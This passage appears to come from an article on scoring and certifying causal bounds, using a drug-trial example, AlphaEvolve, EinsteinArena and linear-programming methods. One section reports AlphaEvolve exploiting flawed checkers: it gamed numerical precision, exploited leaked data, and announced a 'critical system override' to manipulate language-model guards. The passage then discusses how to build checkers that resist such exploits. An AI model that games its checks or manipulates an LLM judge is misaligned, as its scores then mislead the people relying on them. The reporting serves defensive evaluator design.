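An answerer who assumes the drug harms nobody (*c* = 0) can replace the range with the point 0.3 without learning anything new about the patients.

Weaker assumptions narrow the range proportionally less. Since *b* = 0.3 + *c*, assuming that the drug harms at most 5% of patients puts *b* between 0.3 and 0.35, and assuming at most 10% puts it between 0.3 and 0.4. In this trial, an answerer who lowers the upper end by one percentage point is claiming that the most patients the drug can harm is also one percentage point lower.

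Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. Scoring reports against the identified set does not determine how strong those assumptions should be. If the evaluator accepts that the drug harms nobody, 0.3 is the perfect answer and the range 0.3 to 0.6 contains 0.3 units of surplus. Without that assumption, the range is the perfect answer and reporting only 0.3 is overreach.

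She therefore has to fix the assumptions before anyone answers, or score them separately. For example, she could request one interval with no assumption about harm, one assuming harm is limited to 5%, and one assuming no harm. The formula gives the correct answer to each request. Establishing whether harm really is that rare requires evidence from outside the trial.

In one method in Maringgele's simulations, the user can narrow the bounds by limiting how much the hidden factor can vary, measured in bits. When he deliberately set the limit too low, the odds that the bounds missed the true average effect rose by a factor of about 1.45 for each additional 0.1 bit of error. In one illustration, a limit 0.2 bits too low raised the predicted chance of a miss from 4% to 9%.

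The direction of this result is plausible, but the numbers may be unreliable. The method also missed in 7.8% of datasets in the main simulation when it used the correct limit. For the share of patients helped, some of its bounds were wider than bounds computed without any assumption about the hidden factor. An extra assumption can never widen a sharp bound, so the calculation may have been faulty.

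False assumptions can also produce a narrow range that looks like a discovery. If 78% of patients at a second hospital recover with the drug and 20% recover without it, the share helped there is between 0.58 and 0.78. If the answerer assumes that this share is the same in both hospitals, only values from 0.58 to 0.60 fit both trials. The more natural explanation is that the hospitals' patients differ. If the recovery rate with the drug were 85% instead of 78%, the second range would start at 0.65, and no value would fit both trials.

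Stoye (2021), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, considers the narrow interval arguably worse than the empty one, because an empty interval at least shows that something is wrong. An evaluator who computes her reference set from a false assumption would give the falsely precise interval full marks.

### Sampling error at the endpoints

Real trials estimate recovery rates from a limited number of patients, so the ends of the identified set are estimates too. With 500 patients in each group, the standard error is about 0.030 for the lower end and 0.022 for the upper end. Enrolling four times as many patients would halve these errors, but the identified set would still be about 0.3 wide.

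Maringgele measured the same kind of variation by drawing 2,000 samples of 500 patients from one artificial population. For the share of patients helped, the upper end of the sharp bounds averaged 0.664 with a standard deviation of 0.022, while the lower end was always 0. Sampling error added little uncertainty compared with the width of the set.

A confidence interval for a bounded quantity can have two aims. In most of the literature, according to Stoye, the aim is to contain the true value with a given probability, wherever in the identified set that value lies. When the set is wide, the interval can miss a value near one end only because of an error at that end, so 95% coverage requires a margin of 1.64 standard errors on each side instead of the usual 1.96. In the trial, this gives 0.251 to 0.636. The other aim is to contain the whole identified set, which is more demanding because an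 error at either end counts as a failure. A margin of 1.96 standard errors is always enough, and it gives 0.241 to 0.643. Containing the whole set is the relevant aim for an evaluator who wants a valid bound.

Stoye's own method also guards against estimated endpoints that cross, as they did in the experiment that prompted his paper. It computes the interval with the 1.64 margins and a 95% interval around a weighted average of the two estimated endpoints. It then reports every value in either interval, so the result is never empty or misleadingly short.

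Sampling error also gives the omission and surplus charges a new role. If the evaluator will score the report against the results of a much larger trial, the answerer has to decide how much margin to add to her estimates. Each endpoint now carries a pinball loss, so her best upper end is one that she thinks has probability

omission charge / (omission charge + surplus charge)

of being at or above the true endpoint. The same holds in reverse for the lower end. With equal charges, she adds no margin and reports 0.3 to 0.6. If omission costs 19 times as much as surplus, the probability is 95% and she adds about 1.64 standard errors at each end. At 39 times, she adds 1.96. The evaluator should therefore choose the charges with care even though any positive pair would do for a set that the answerer knows exactly.

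## How can narrow bounds be rewarded when only their validity can be checked?

An evaluator who cannot compute the identified set may still be able to follow the answerer's argument for a bound. In the drug trial, for instance, patients who recover only with the drug must all be among the 60% who fail to recover without it, so their share is at most 0.6. The evaluator can confirm this proof without knowing whether a better one would lower the limit to 0.5.

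For a quantity between 0 and 1, the simplest reward for a reported interval of width *w* is 1 − *w* if the evaluator verifies that the bound is valid, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a bound earns 1 minus its width if it passes the validity check and 0 if it fails. If the check never errs, 0.2 to 0.8 earns 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.6 earns 0.7. The vacuous answer, 0 to 1, earns 0 because its width is 1, and the point 0.45 earns 0 because no correct argument supports it. Narrowing a bound raises its reward as long as the bound stays valid. The sharp bound therefore earns the most, because it is the narrowest valid one, even though the evaluator never learns which bound it is.

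The formula resembles what Schlag and van der Weele's rule pays when an interval contains the outcome, but under their rule a forecaster can gain by leaving out unlikely values. Here, an answer that leaves out any value in the identified set fails the check. The formula fails to reward honesty only when the evidence excludes nothing. Every answer to such a question earns 0, so the evaluator needs to add a small bonus for verified bounds to make the honest answer score higher than an invalid one.

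An answerer may also doubt her own proof. Suppose she is sure of the bound 0.2 to 0.8 and 60% sure that her proof of 0.3 to 0.6 is valid. The narrower bound scores 0.42 on average and the wider one scores 0.40, so she will submit the narrower one, and 40% of the time the evaluator will get nothing usable. If she can submit both, and the evaluator scores the narrowest one that passes, the evaluator still gets the wider bound when the narrower one fails.

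### When the check makes mistakes

Suppose the identified set is 0.9 wide, the check passes 20% of invalid bounds, and it rejects 20% of valid ones. (These rates are invented for illustration.) The evaluator deducts a penalty *c* for each rejected bound. The vacuous answer needs no proof and always pays 0. The expected rewards are:

- sharp bound: 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2*c* = 0.08 − 0.2*c*
- single point: 0.2 × 1 − 0.8*c* = 0.2 − 0.8*c*
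- vacuous answer: 0

Only the sharp bound or the point can be the best answer. Widening the sharp bound, or widening the point to an interval that is still invalid, lowers what the answer earns without making it pass more often.

| Penalty *c* | Sharp bound | Single point | Vacuous answer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | **0.20** | 0 | Point |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | **0.12** | 0 | Point |
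| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | Point and sharp bound tie |
| 0.3 | **0.02** | −0.04 | 0 | Sharp bound |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.12 | 0 | Sharp bound and vacuous answer tie |
| 0.5 | −0.02 | −0.20 | **0** | Vacuous answer |

The sharp bound beats the point when 0.6*c* is greater than 0.12, so *c* must be above 0.2. It beats the vacuous answer when 0.2*c* is less than 0.08, so *c* must be below 0.4.

More generally, let *a* be the chance that an invalid bound passes, *r* the chance that a valid one fails, and *W* the width of the identified set. If *a* + *r* is less than 1, the sharp bound is best when

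[*a* − (1 − *r*)(1 − *W*)] / (1 − *a* − *r*) < *c* < (1 − *r*)(1 − *W*) / *r*.

The temptations to overclaim with a point and to retreat to a vacuous interval both grow with *W*. The sharp bound's reward for passing, 1 − *W*, shrinks toward zero as the evidence becomes less informative, while a point that wrongly passes still earns 1 and a wrongful rejection still loses *c*. With the same error rates and an identified set only 0.3 wide, as in the drug trial, any penalty below 2.8, including zero, makes the sharp bound the best answer. No penalty does so once the set is wider than 0.9375.

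The evaluator can choose the penalty *c* without knowing *W*. If she sets *c* to *a*/(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 here, a point answer earns zero on average. If any penalty can make the sharp bound the best answer, this one does. She can also require a bound to pass two checks. If their errors are independent, this lets through only 4% of invalid bounds and raises the limit on *W* from 0.9375 to about 0.977, but it also rejects 36% of valid bounds.

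### Searching for holes in the checker

An acceptance rate of 20% applies to an answerer who cannot predict which invalid bounds will pass. If she can make ten independent attempts without penalty, her chance of having at least one accepted rises to 89%. A program that makes thousands of attempts, and sees the score of each, may find a systematic gap in the checking that a human would miss.

AlphaEvolve, built by Google DeepMind, searches in this way. A language model writes and revises computer programs, the programs produce mathematical objects, and checking code scores the objects. The best-scoring programs become the starting point for the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 problems, most of which involve bounding a number (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026),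 it slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 and matched it in 36.

One of the problems is the kissing number in eleven dimensions, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. Any arrangement proves a lower bound if a check of the distances confirms that it meets these conditions. AlphaEvolve raised that bound from 592 to 593, while the best upper bound is 868. The true answer is a single number within these bounds, and it remains unknown because proofs are missing, not because data are missing as in the drug trial.

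Another problem asks for the set of pairs of constants for which a certain inequality holds for every polynomial of a given degree whose roots sum to zero. A single polynomial that violates the inequality for some pairs excludes those pairs, and Georgiev and colleagues set the score to minus the area not yet excluded. They expected the search to confirm a region they had already worked out, but it stopped at a slightly larger one. They then found that they had overlooked a consequence of the roots summing to zero, and another mathematician later proved the two inequalities that the search had suggested. Scoring the result against the expected region would have penalized a correct answer for being too large.

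The checkers were not always sound. In *math discovery at scale*, Tao (2025) calls AlphaEvolve "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the code that he and his coauthors wrote. One problem asks for a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, so AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place. After a later score penalized very short sides, the search found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance, but never four.

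In a problem about integrals, the checker approximated each integral numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing highly irregular functions that exploited the approximation and got what Georgiev and colleagues call "impossibly high scores". *Evolving Ranking Functions*, a 2026 study, reports that early AlphaEvolve runs exploited a running count that the researchers had inadvertently left in the data.

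Using a language model as the checker adds another weak point. Georgiev and colleagues had cheap language models play the guards in a logic puzzle that offers up to $110 for good questions. AlphaEvolve found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the models misinterpreted the questions. It reached $110 after its program began announcing a "critical system override" that required truthful answers. The guards were part of the puzzle and did not check proofs, but a model that does is open to the same kind of manipulation.

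These cases suggest that a penalty is a poor defense against a search program, because once the program finds a flaw in the checker, it can exploit that flaw without being rejected or penalized. They don't provide an error rate for the formula above.

### Building a checker that is hard to exploit

Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible rounding error. Where a measurement is uncertain, he would score the worst case. His team did this for the "moving sofa" problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. The checker counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move.

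For a three-dimensional version, this gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81, compared with an estimate of 1.84. Both exceed the estimates for two earlier designs, 1.74 and 1.77. The conservative check reduced the answer's credited volume by about 0.03 but did not reject it. The same approach would work for intervals, since a checker can move each endpoint outward by the largest possible error and score the wider interval.

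Zhang (2026), in *The Endless Exam*, tests language models on 69 mathematical construction problems and uses two separately written checkers. The second checker accepted every model construction that the first had judged valid, and both rejected all the deliberately invalid test cases. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI research agent that audits its own tasks. For one task, the auditor wrote 18 files designed to fool the checker, using tricks such as wrong lengths and digits from other alphabets, and the checker accepted none. This is reassuring about those tricks, but the sample is small. Even if the files had been a random selection of invalid answers, the result would be compatible with a false acceptance rate of up to 15%, at 95% confidence.

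Estimates of the work involved vary. Georgiev and colleagues needed up to a few hours on average to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve users, reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves it to mathematicians to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics.

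A strict pass-or-fail reward also gives the answerer no sign that an invalid attempt came close. For the kissing problem, Georgiev and colleagues therefore gave AlphaEvolve a score based on the total overlap between spheres. Once the overlap was small enough, a mathematical argument could turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. An evaluator can use a graded score like this to guide the search and still reward only bounds that pass the strict check.

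### When narrowing takes work

Even with a perfect check, an answerer stops early if the next improvement costs her more than it pays. Suppose an evaluator pays $100 × (1 − *w*) for a bound of width *w* on the share of patients helped by the drug. The answerer starts with the vacuous interval, values her time at $10 an hour, and halves the surplus width with each hour of work.

| Hour | Width afterward | Gain from this hour |
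|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | $35.00 |
| 2 | 0.475 | $17.50 |
| 3 | 0.388 | $8.75 |

The answerer stops after two hours with a bound of width 0.475, although the identified set is 0.3 wide. To get her within 0.01 of the sharp bound, the evaluator would have to pay about $1,830 per unit of width removed, instead of $100, so that a seventh hour is worth her time. The evaluator sees a valid bound either way and can't tell whether she stopped because the evidence allowed nothing narrower or because more work wasn't worth her hourly rate.

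Extra effort can also lower a score if it leaves no valid answer to submit. Zhang scores missing and invalid answers as zero. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.9 at its medium reasoning setting and 43.7 at its high setting, where 32 of its 69 responses ran out of their word budget. Asking for a safe bound first and rewarding later improvements would reduce this risk.

### Choosing a baseline

The evaluator can base the reward on the absolute width of the bounds, the share of the trivial width they remove, or their improvement on the best known bound. The trivial width is the width of the range anyone can state without doing any work.

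Suppose one quantity obviously lies within a range of width 0.1 and another within a range of width 1, and an hour's work halves either range. A reward of 1 − *w*, where *w* is the width of the reported interval, gives the answerer 0.9 for the first quantity before any work and only 0.05 more after an hour. The same hour earns an extra 0.5 on the second quantity, so the answerer neglects the first. If the reward is instead the fraction by which the answerer narrows the obvious range, an hour on either quantity earns 0.5. This suits an evaluator who cares equally about both questions, but not one who cares about total width. It also requires her to know the obvious range, and if she sets it too wide, she rewards narrowing that took no work.

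Scoring a bound by how much it improves on the best known one rewards only new knowledge. One of the constants that Georgiev and colleagues studied measures how closely a certain operation on functions can approach a theoretical limit of 1. Any single function proves a lower bound, and because the limit is 1, that bound equals 1 minus the width of the remaining interval. The last row comes from *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) by Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, who run EinsteinArena, a platform on which AI agents work on open problems. The last two columns are calculated from the published bounds.

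| Source of the bound | Lower bound (1 − width) | Improvement on best known | Share of remaining width removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier literature | 0.889 | – | – |
| AlphaEvolve, quick experiment | 0.896 | 0.007 | 6% |
| Boyer and Li | 0.902 | 0.005 | 5% |
| AlphaEvolve, longer run | 0.961 | 0.059 | 60% |
| EinsteinArena agents | 0.963 | 0.002 | 4% |

A reward for absolute width would pay 0.889 to someone who copied the earlier bound and only 0.073 more for everything discovered since.

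The last column is also flawed, because an answerer paid by it could earn more by releasing her result in steps. If one answerer had made all four improvements, their shares would add up to 76%, but going directly from the earlier bound to the last one removes only 66%. Paying for the reduction in width itself gives her 0.073 in total however she divides it.

Rewarding only new records gives no credit for constructions that fall short. None of the models Zhang tested beat any of the 30 published records, so each would have earned zero on those problems. Zhang's main score divides the size of a model's construction by the size of the record. On the same 30 problems, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.76 for models without tools, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.998 with code and web access. Some of that score may come from looking up published constructions, which would earn nothing under a reward for improving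 on the record.

Zhang also reports the "gap closed" between the record and a proven limit. If the record is *h*, the limit is *b* and a new construction has size *s*, the gap closed is ln(*s*/*h*)/ln(*b*/*h*), or zero if there is no improvement. In one problem the limit is 11.6 times the record, so doubling the record would close 28% of the gap. Closing all of it may be impossible, because the true maximum may be well below the proven limit.

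A reward for improvement also depends on a correct record. The *Infinity Machine* task was to find a large set of binary words that differ sufficiently from one another, and it listed the record as 215 words. The auditor found a set of 223 on EinsteinArena's public leaderboard. Without the audit, a set of 216 would have counted as a discovery. Conversely, a false record that looks too good makes real progress appear worthless. *A curated collection of optimization constants*, a public list of the best known bounds, warns readers that it does not certify its entries as correct.

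### Letting answerers compete

Competition can make a small gain worth a large effort. Suppose two answerers in the drug example have both reached a width of 0.475 and would split a $100 prize for the narrowest valid bound. A third hour costs one of them $10 and wins her another $50 if her rival has stopped. The same hour earned only $8.75 under the proportional payment.

Georgiev and colleagues, for example, had stopped at 0.896 after a quick experiment and resumed the search when they saw Boyer and Li's better bound. A rival's result also shows that a better answer exists. On a problem about finding small sets of points, AlphaEvolve did much better once the researchers told it that a much smaller set existed, even though they didn't say how to build one. A competitor's verified answer can provide this kind of hint when the evaluator doesn't know the sharp bound.

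Agents on EinsteinArena both compete and cooperate, since its checkers, leaderboards and best solutions are public. By May 2026, two months after its launch, they had set records on 11 problems. In the kissing problem, one agent started from another's nearly valid arrangement and reduced the remaining overlaps to almost nothing. It then found that most of the inner products between the spheres' position vectors, which determine the distances between spheres, were close to simple whole numbers, and rounded them. This gave a valid arrangement of 594 spheres, which agents later extended to 604.

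But competitors who share a method also share its limits. If two answerers run the same program on the drug trial and both report 0.2 to 0.8, their agreement is no evidence that the bound is sharp. The record for the kissing number in eleven dimensions stood at 582 for roughly 40 years, and it was at least 22 too low. Tao suggests that AlphaEvolve's failure to disprove famous conjectures may mean that they are true, or that it tried the same obvious constructions as earlier researchers. Variety can help. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes got better results by occasionally mixing in cheaper language models than by using only the most capable ones, perhaps because different models produce different approaches.

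Competitors may also hold back. The two answerers in the drug example could agree to stop at 0.475, split the prize and save themselves the work. On an open platform, an agent that publishes a good solution lets others refine it and take first place. To take first place on EinsteinArena, a submission must beat the current best by a minimum amount, which Bianchi and colleagues set for each problem to exclude insignificant changes. This minimum prevents trivial copying, but if every new record earned a fixed prize, an agent would know how small an improvement it could release and still be paid.

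Suppose the narrowest known bound has width 0.8, an answerer has privately found one of width 0.2, and the evaluator accepts one submission from her per month. If the reward is the share of the remaining width removed, submitting 0.2 now earns 75%. Submitting 0.4 now and 0.2 next month earns 50% each time, so she earns more on average by waiting if the chance that a rival reaches 0.2 first is less than one half. If the evaluator instead rewards the reduction in width, she earns 0.6 by submitting 0.2 now and can't earn more by waiting, so any risk from a rival gives her a reason to submit at once.

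## Can it be proved that a bound could not be narrower?

An evaluator who checks only that a bound is valid does not learn whether a narrower bound would also be valid. The answerer can prove that the bound is sharp, meaning it could not be narrower, by supplying just two models that fit the data, one in which the quantity equals the lower end of the bound and one in which it equals the upper end. Proving validity takes a general argument, because a valid bound has to hold in every model that fits the data.

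In the drug trial, let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* again be the shares of patients who recover either way, only if treated, only if untreated, and never. The trial fixes *a* + *b* at 0.7 and *a* + *c* at 0.4, and the four shares add up to 1. Two lines prove that *b* lies between 0.3 and 0.6:

- *b* = (*a* + *b*) − (*a* + *c*) + *c* = 0.3 + *c*, which is at least 0.3 because *c* cannot be negative.
- *b* = 1 − (*a* + *c*) − *d* = 0.6 − *d*, which is at most 0.6 because *d* cannot be negative.

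The populations with the fewest and the most patients helped then prove that the bound is sharp:

| Either way | Only if treated | Only if untreated | Never | Recover with the drug | Recover without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | **0.3** | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 |
| 0.1 | **0.6** | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 |

Each row is a witness, a fully specified model that fits the data and assumptions and gives the quantity a particular value. Every valid bound must contain both 0.3 and 0.6, so none can be narrower than 0.3 to 0.6. The evaluator can confirm this by addition, without knowing how the answerer found the two populations. The second row also shows that a reported bound of 0.3 to 0.5 overreaches, because it excludes 0.6.

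### Proof by multipliers

The two-line proof uses a method that works for any linear program. A linear program is the problem of finding the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum of unknowns when the data fix other weighted sums of them. Here the unknowns are the four shares, none of which can be negative.

To prove an upper limit, the answerer multiplies each known equation by a number she chooses and adds the results. If every share has at least as much weight in the combined equation as in the target, the combined total is an upper limit on the target. For example, subtracting "*a* + *c* = 0.4" from "the shares add up to 1" gives *b* + *d* = 0.6, so *b* is at most 0.6. Using only "*a* + *b* = 0.7" gives an upper limit of 0.7 on *b*, which is valid but not sharp.

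The dual problem is to find the best multipliers, and the primal problem is to find the most extreme fitting population. Any suitable set of multipliers proves a bound, and any fitting population is a witness. By a standard theorem, the best multipliers and the most extreme population give the same number in any linear program with a finite optimum. So every sharp bound has a complete proof of this kind, even if no one has found it.

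*Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) estimates the best multipliers from data and shows that the resulting bounds are valid however poor the estimates are, as long as the multipliers meet the condition on the weights. Estimated multipliers may violate that condition, so the method corrects them with a grid search for each observation it uses to compute the bound.

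### Scoring the certified gap

Suppose an answerer has proved that a quantity lies between *L* and *U*, and has found witnesses at *l* and *u*. No valid bound can exclude *l* or *u*, so nobody can narrow hers by more than

(*l* − *L*) + (*U* − *u*).

This is the certified gap. With fewer than two witnesses, it equals the full width of the bound. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the evaluator can give a reward of 1 minus the gap. The table shows this reward at each stage of an answerer's work on the drug problem, alongside 1 minus the width, which the evaluator would give if she could check only validity.

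| Proved bound | Witnesses | Certified gap | 1 − width | 1 − gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | None | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.7 | None | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0 to 0.7 | 0.35 and 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.35 and 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

An unfinished search earns credit at every step, and the evaluator can see how much might remain to be done. But the gap alone does not distinguish a loose bound from a poor search for witnesses. In the fourth row, the bound is already sharp, but the evaluator knows only that at most 0.15 of its width is avoidable. If the answerer had reported 0.2 to 0.8 with witnesses at 0.3 and 0.6, the gap would be 0.3, and all of it would be avoidable.

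This reward also helps when the evidence is weak and the evaluator sometimes misjudges proofs. Suppose the identified set runs from 0.05 to 0.95, and the evaluator accepts 20% of faulty proofs and rejects 20% of sound ones. When she rejects a proof, she uses the trivial bound, 0 to 1, and keeps the answerer's witnesses. On average, the sharp bound with its two witnesses then earns 0.98, the trivial bound with the same witnesses earns 0.90, and a single point with a faulty proof earns 0.20. When the reward was 1 minus the width, the point earned the most unless the evaluator chose a suitable penalty for rejected bounds.

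However, a certified gap of zero earns full marks even if the evidence rules out nothing. An answerer who can choose her own questions could earn full marks repeatedly by picking uninformative datasets and proving that they are uninformative. The evaluator should therefore choose the questions or reward narrow bounds separately.

### Programs that find the bounds

Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced the linear-programming approach to causal bounds in 1994. Their main example involves a randomized offer, such as a place in a training program, that people may accept or refuse. Each person has one of four enrollment types (always, never, only with an offer, only without one) and one of four outcome types like those in the drug trial. The share of people in each of the 16 combinations is unknown, but the data fix certain sums of these shares.

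In an example from *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026), the probability of a good outcome if everyone enrolled lies between 0.283 and 0.615. If the analyst assumes only that the offer precedes enrollment and enrollment precedes the outcome, the range widens to between 0.154 and 0.705.

A numerical solution applies to one dataset. Sachs, Jonzon and colleagues (2021), in *A General Method for Deriving Tight Symbolic Bounds on Causal Effects*, derive formulas that work for any dataset. Their software, described in *Accessible Computation of Tight Symbolic Bounds on Causal Effects* (2022), lists the corner points of the set of permitted multipliers. Each corner gives one formula, and one of these formulas always gives the best bound. The drug trial has two corners for each end. The two for the upper end are the sets of multipliers tried above, which gave limits of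 0.6 and 0.7.

Sachs and colleagues guarantee sharpness if the analyst can divide the variables into two groups that meet four conditions (the first group may be empty):

1. Any direct influence between the groups runs from the first to the second.
2. No hidden cause affects both groups.
3. A hidden cause affects every variable in the first group.
4. A hidden cause affects every variable in the second group.

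In a wider class of problems, their method still gives valid bounds but does not guarantee that they are sharp.

The number of unknowns grows very fast. An outcome with two possible values and five yes-or-no causes can respond to those causes in 2³² ways, or about 4.3 billion. In *Scalable Computation of Causal Bounds*, Shridharan and Iyengar (2023) combine unknowns that produce the same observations. This shrinks the program by orders of magnitude without changing the bounds. They also offer a fast approximate method for still larger problems.

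Formulas can also become unmanageable. *Fundamental Limits and Optimal Methods for Sharp Analytical Causal Bounds* (Boushehrian, Badri and colleagues, 2026) studies problems like the randomized offer with more possible outcomes. It proves that any sharp formula for the average effect requires choosing among a number of terms that grows exponentially with the number of outcome values. This contradicts some recent papers, which had claimed or conjectured that much simpler formulas could be sharp. An evaluator who relied on such a claim to reward a bound for sharpness would have rewarded one that was wider than necessary.

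### When unknowns multiply

Linear programming fails when the constraints multiply unknowns. For instance, if two hidden causes are independent, the share of people with a given combination of them is the product of two unknown shares. *An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings* (Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that causal questions about discrete data (variables with a limited number of values) reduce to programs with such products. As Maringgele explains, their software takes a causal diagram, a target quantity, a list of assumptions and the data.

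The software uses branch and bound, which divides the possible values of the unknowns into boxes and replaces each product with straight-line limits that hold throughout the box. This gives a linear program whose solution is a valid but possibly loose bound. Smaller boxes give tighter limits, and any fitting model the search finds is a witness. According to Bellot, the procedure returns either sharp bounds or valid outer bounds with a certified gap.

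Bellot uses the same technique on an example in which a treatment affects an outcome, which affects a later measurement. One hidden cause influences the treatment and the outcome, and a second, independent hidden cause influences the treatment and the later measurement. The target is the probability of the outcome if everyone were treated.

| | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Proved limit | 0.0213 | 0.5823 |
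| Witness | 0.0218 | 0.5818 |

The certified gap is 0.001, so the answer is settled for most purposes. An analyst who ignored the later measurement would get an interval of 0.017 to 0.618, which is also valid but, by the proved limits, at least 0.04 wider than necessary.

Once the gap is zero, only new data or stronger assumptions can narrow the bound. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) describes how each additional experiment adds a constraint to the program in Duarte and colleagues' framework.

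### A formula with sharpness only conjectured

The drug trial has two treatments and two outcomes. Suppose instead that patients receive no drug, a low dose or a high dose, and recover not at all, partly or fully. A randomized trial might find that 80% of patients would not recover at all without the drug, 90% would recover partly on the low dose and 70% would recover fully on the high dose. For what share of patients would all three be true?

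At most 70% of patients can meet all three conditions, and this upper end is reached if the 70% who meet the third condition also meet the other two. The share is lowest when the 20%, 10% and 30% of patients who fail the respective conditions are all different people. Together they make up 60% of the population, so the remaining 40% meet every condition. Any overlap would increase that share. The sharp bound is therefore 0.4 to 0.7.

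The problem is much harder when the analyst also has data on people who chose their own treatment. With *n* treatments and *n* outcomes, Balke's program has *n*ⁿ × *n* unknowns, which is 1,024 for *n* = 4 and 100 billion for *n* = 10. Shu and Li (2026) report in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* that a paper by Shu and coauthors earlier that year gave short formulas for any *n*. The earlier paper proved the formulas valid in every case and confirmed numerically that they were sharp for three and four values, but left sharpness in general as a conjecture.

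Shu and Li have proved the conjecture. For the upper end, they show how to build a population that reaches the formula's value. For the lower end, they model the problem as sending as much of the population as possible through a network without adding to the target share. By a classical theorem, the largest flow through such a network equals the smallest capacity of any cut, so they can use a flow to construct an example population and a cut to prove a bound. A question with ten conditions has 1,024 cuts, but Shu and Li show that only 12 need to be checked.

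Before this proof, an evaluator with a ten-value question could already have rewarded the formula's validity. She could also have rewarded its sharpness for a particular dataset if the answerer had supplied a witness at each end of the bound. There are 100 billion unknowns but only 200 equations from the data, and a linear program always has a best solution with no more nonzero unknowns than equations. Each witness could therefore be a list of at most 200 shares, which is easy to check even if it was hard to find.

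She could not have rewarded the claim that the formula is sharp for every dataset, because two witnesses show that it is sharp for only one. The checks for three and four values made the conjecture more plausible, but a single larger dataset could have refuted it. Now that the conjecture has been proved, anyone who applies the formula correctly to exact percentages deserves full marks without supplying a witness.

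### When is one linear program enough?

The four conditions of Sachs and colleagues are sufficient for sharpness but not necessary, so an evaluator could not infer from a failed condition that a linear program would give loose bounds. Bellot gives an exact criterion for diagrams in which each group of variables linked by hidden causes has at most two such causes. One linear program gives the sharp bounds for every dataset with no zero probabilities if and only if the problem passes three tests. Roughly, they require that:

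- any part of the diagram that the program leaves out imposes no hidden restrictions on the data;
- the hidden causes in each remaining part overlap in a simple enough way;
- the target does not multiply unknowns from different parts.

One of Bellot's examples passes these tests but does not meet the four earlier conditions. In it, a treatment affects an intermediate step, which affects an outcome, and one hidden cause influences both the treatment and the intermediate step. Applying the older algorithm anyway gives a bound of 0.270 to 0.770 for the probability of the outcome if everyone were treated. The sharp bound is 0.470 to 0.570, a fifth as wide.

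An evaluator could have discovered the surplus in this dataset without Bellot's theorem. The software by Duarte and colleagues also found 0.470 to 0.570 and closed the gap, although Bellot stopped it at a 25-second limit, while the linear program took about a millisecond. With the theorem, she can know from the diagram alone, before she sees any data, that a linear program will be sharp. She could then reward an answerer for choosing the right method.

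Bellot's software reports whether it has certified a bound as sharp. An uncertified bound may still be sharp, so the evaluator should not treat the lack of a certificate as evidence that the bound is wider than necessary. In one case, three hidden causes each influence a different pair of the variables in the chain, so the theorem does not apply. The software returns a bound of 0.270 to 0.770 and marks it as uncertified.

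But the same table contains a version with only two of those hidden causes, for which the software certifies 0.270 to 0.770 as sharp. Any model with two hidden causes is also a model with three, one of which has no effect. The witnesses for the simpler version therefore prove that the uncertified bound is sharp too, at least to the three decimals reported. An answerer who pointed this out would deserve full marks, but she would not get them under a score based only on the software's label.

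### Where certificates run out

All these programs require variables with a limited number of values. A continuous variable such as blood pressure can affect an outcome in infinitely many ways, so the analyst can't list the response types. She can group the readings into bands, but then the certificate applies only to the banded data, and a method that uses the exact readings might give a narrower bound.

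Products of unknowns also make bounds hard to compute. Rossetto and Antonucci (2026), in *Partial Identification Under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, note that the general bounding problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A search may have to stop with a wide gap, and the evaluator then cannot tell how much of it further computing would close. Cooper, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Imperfect Research Designs*, propose improvements to make automated bounding practical for applied social science. Bellot leaves open which diagrams with three or more overlapping hidden causes allow a linear program.

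Rossetto and Antonucci avoid the products by assuming only an order in which the variables can affect one another. They can then compute the bounds with one linear program, and they prove the bounds sharp by constructing models that reach them. The range is usually wider than with a full causal diagram, because the order alone carries less information. In Bellot's example of the randomized offer, the ranges 0.154 to 0.705 and 0.283 to 0.615 are both sharp, each under its own assumptions.

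A certificate cannot show which assumptions are right. A doctor who is sure that the drug harms nobody will reject the witness for 0.6, in which the drug prevents recovery in 30% of patients. But the evaluator can see exactly what they disagree about and ask the doctor for evidence that no such patients exist.

The certificates also take the percentages in the data as exact, so the evaluator still has to allow for sampling error at each end.

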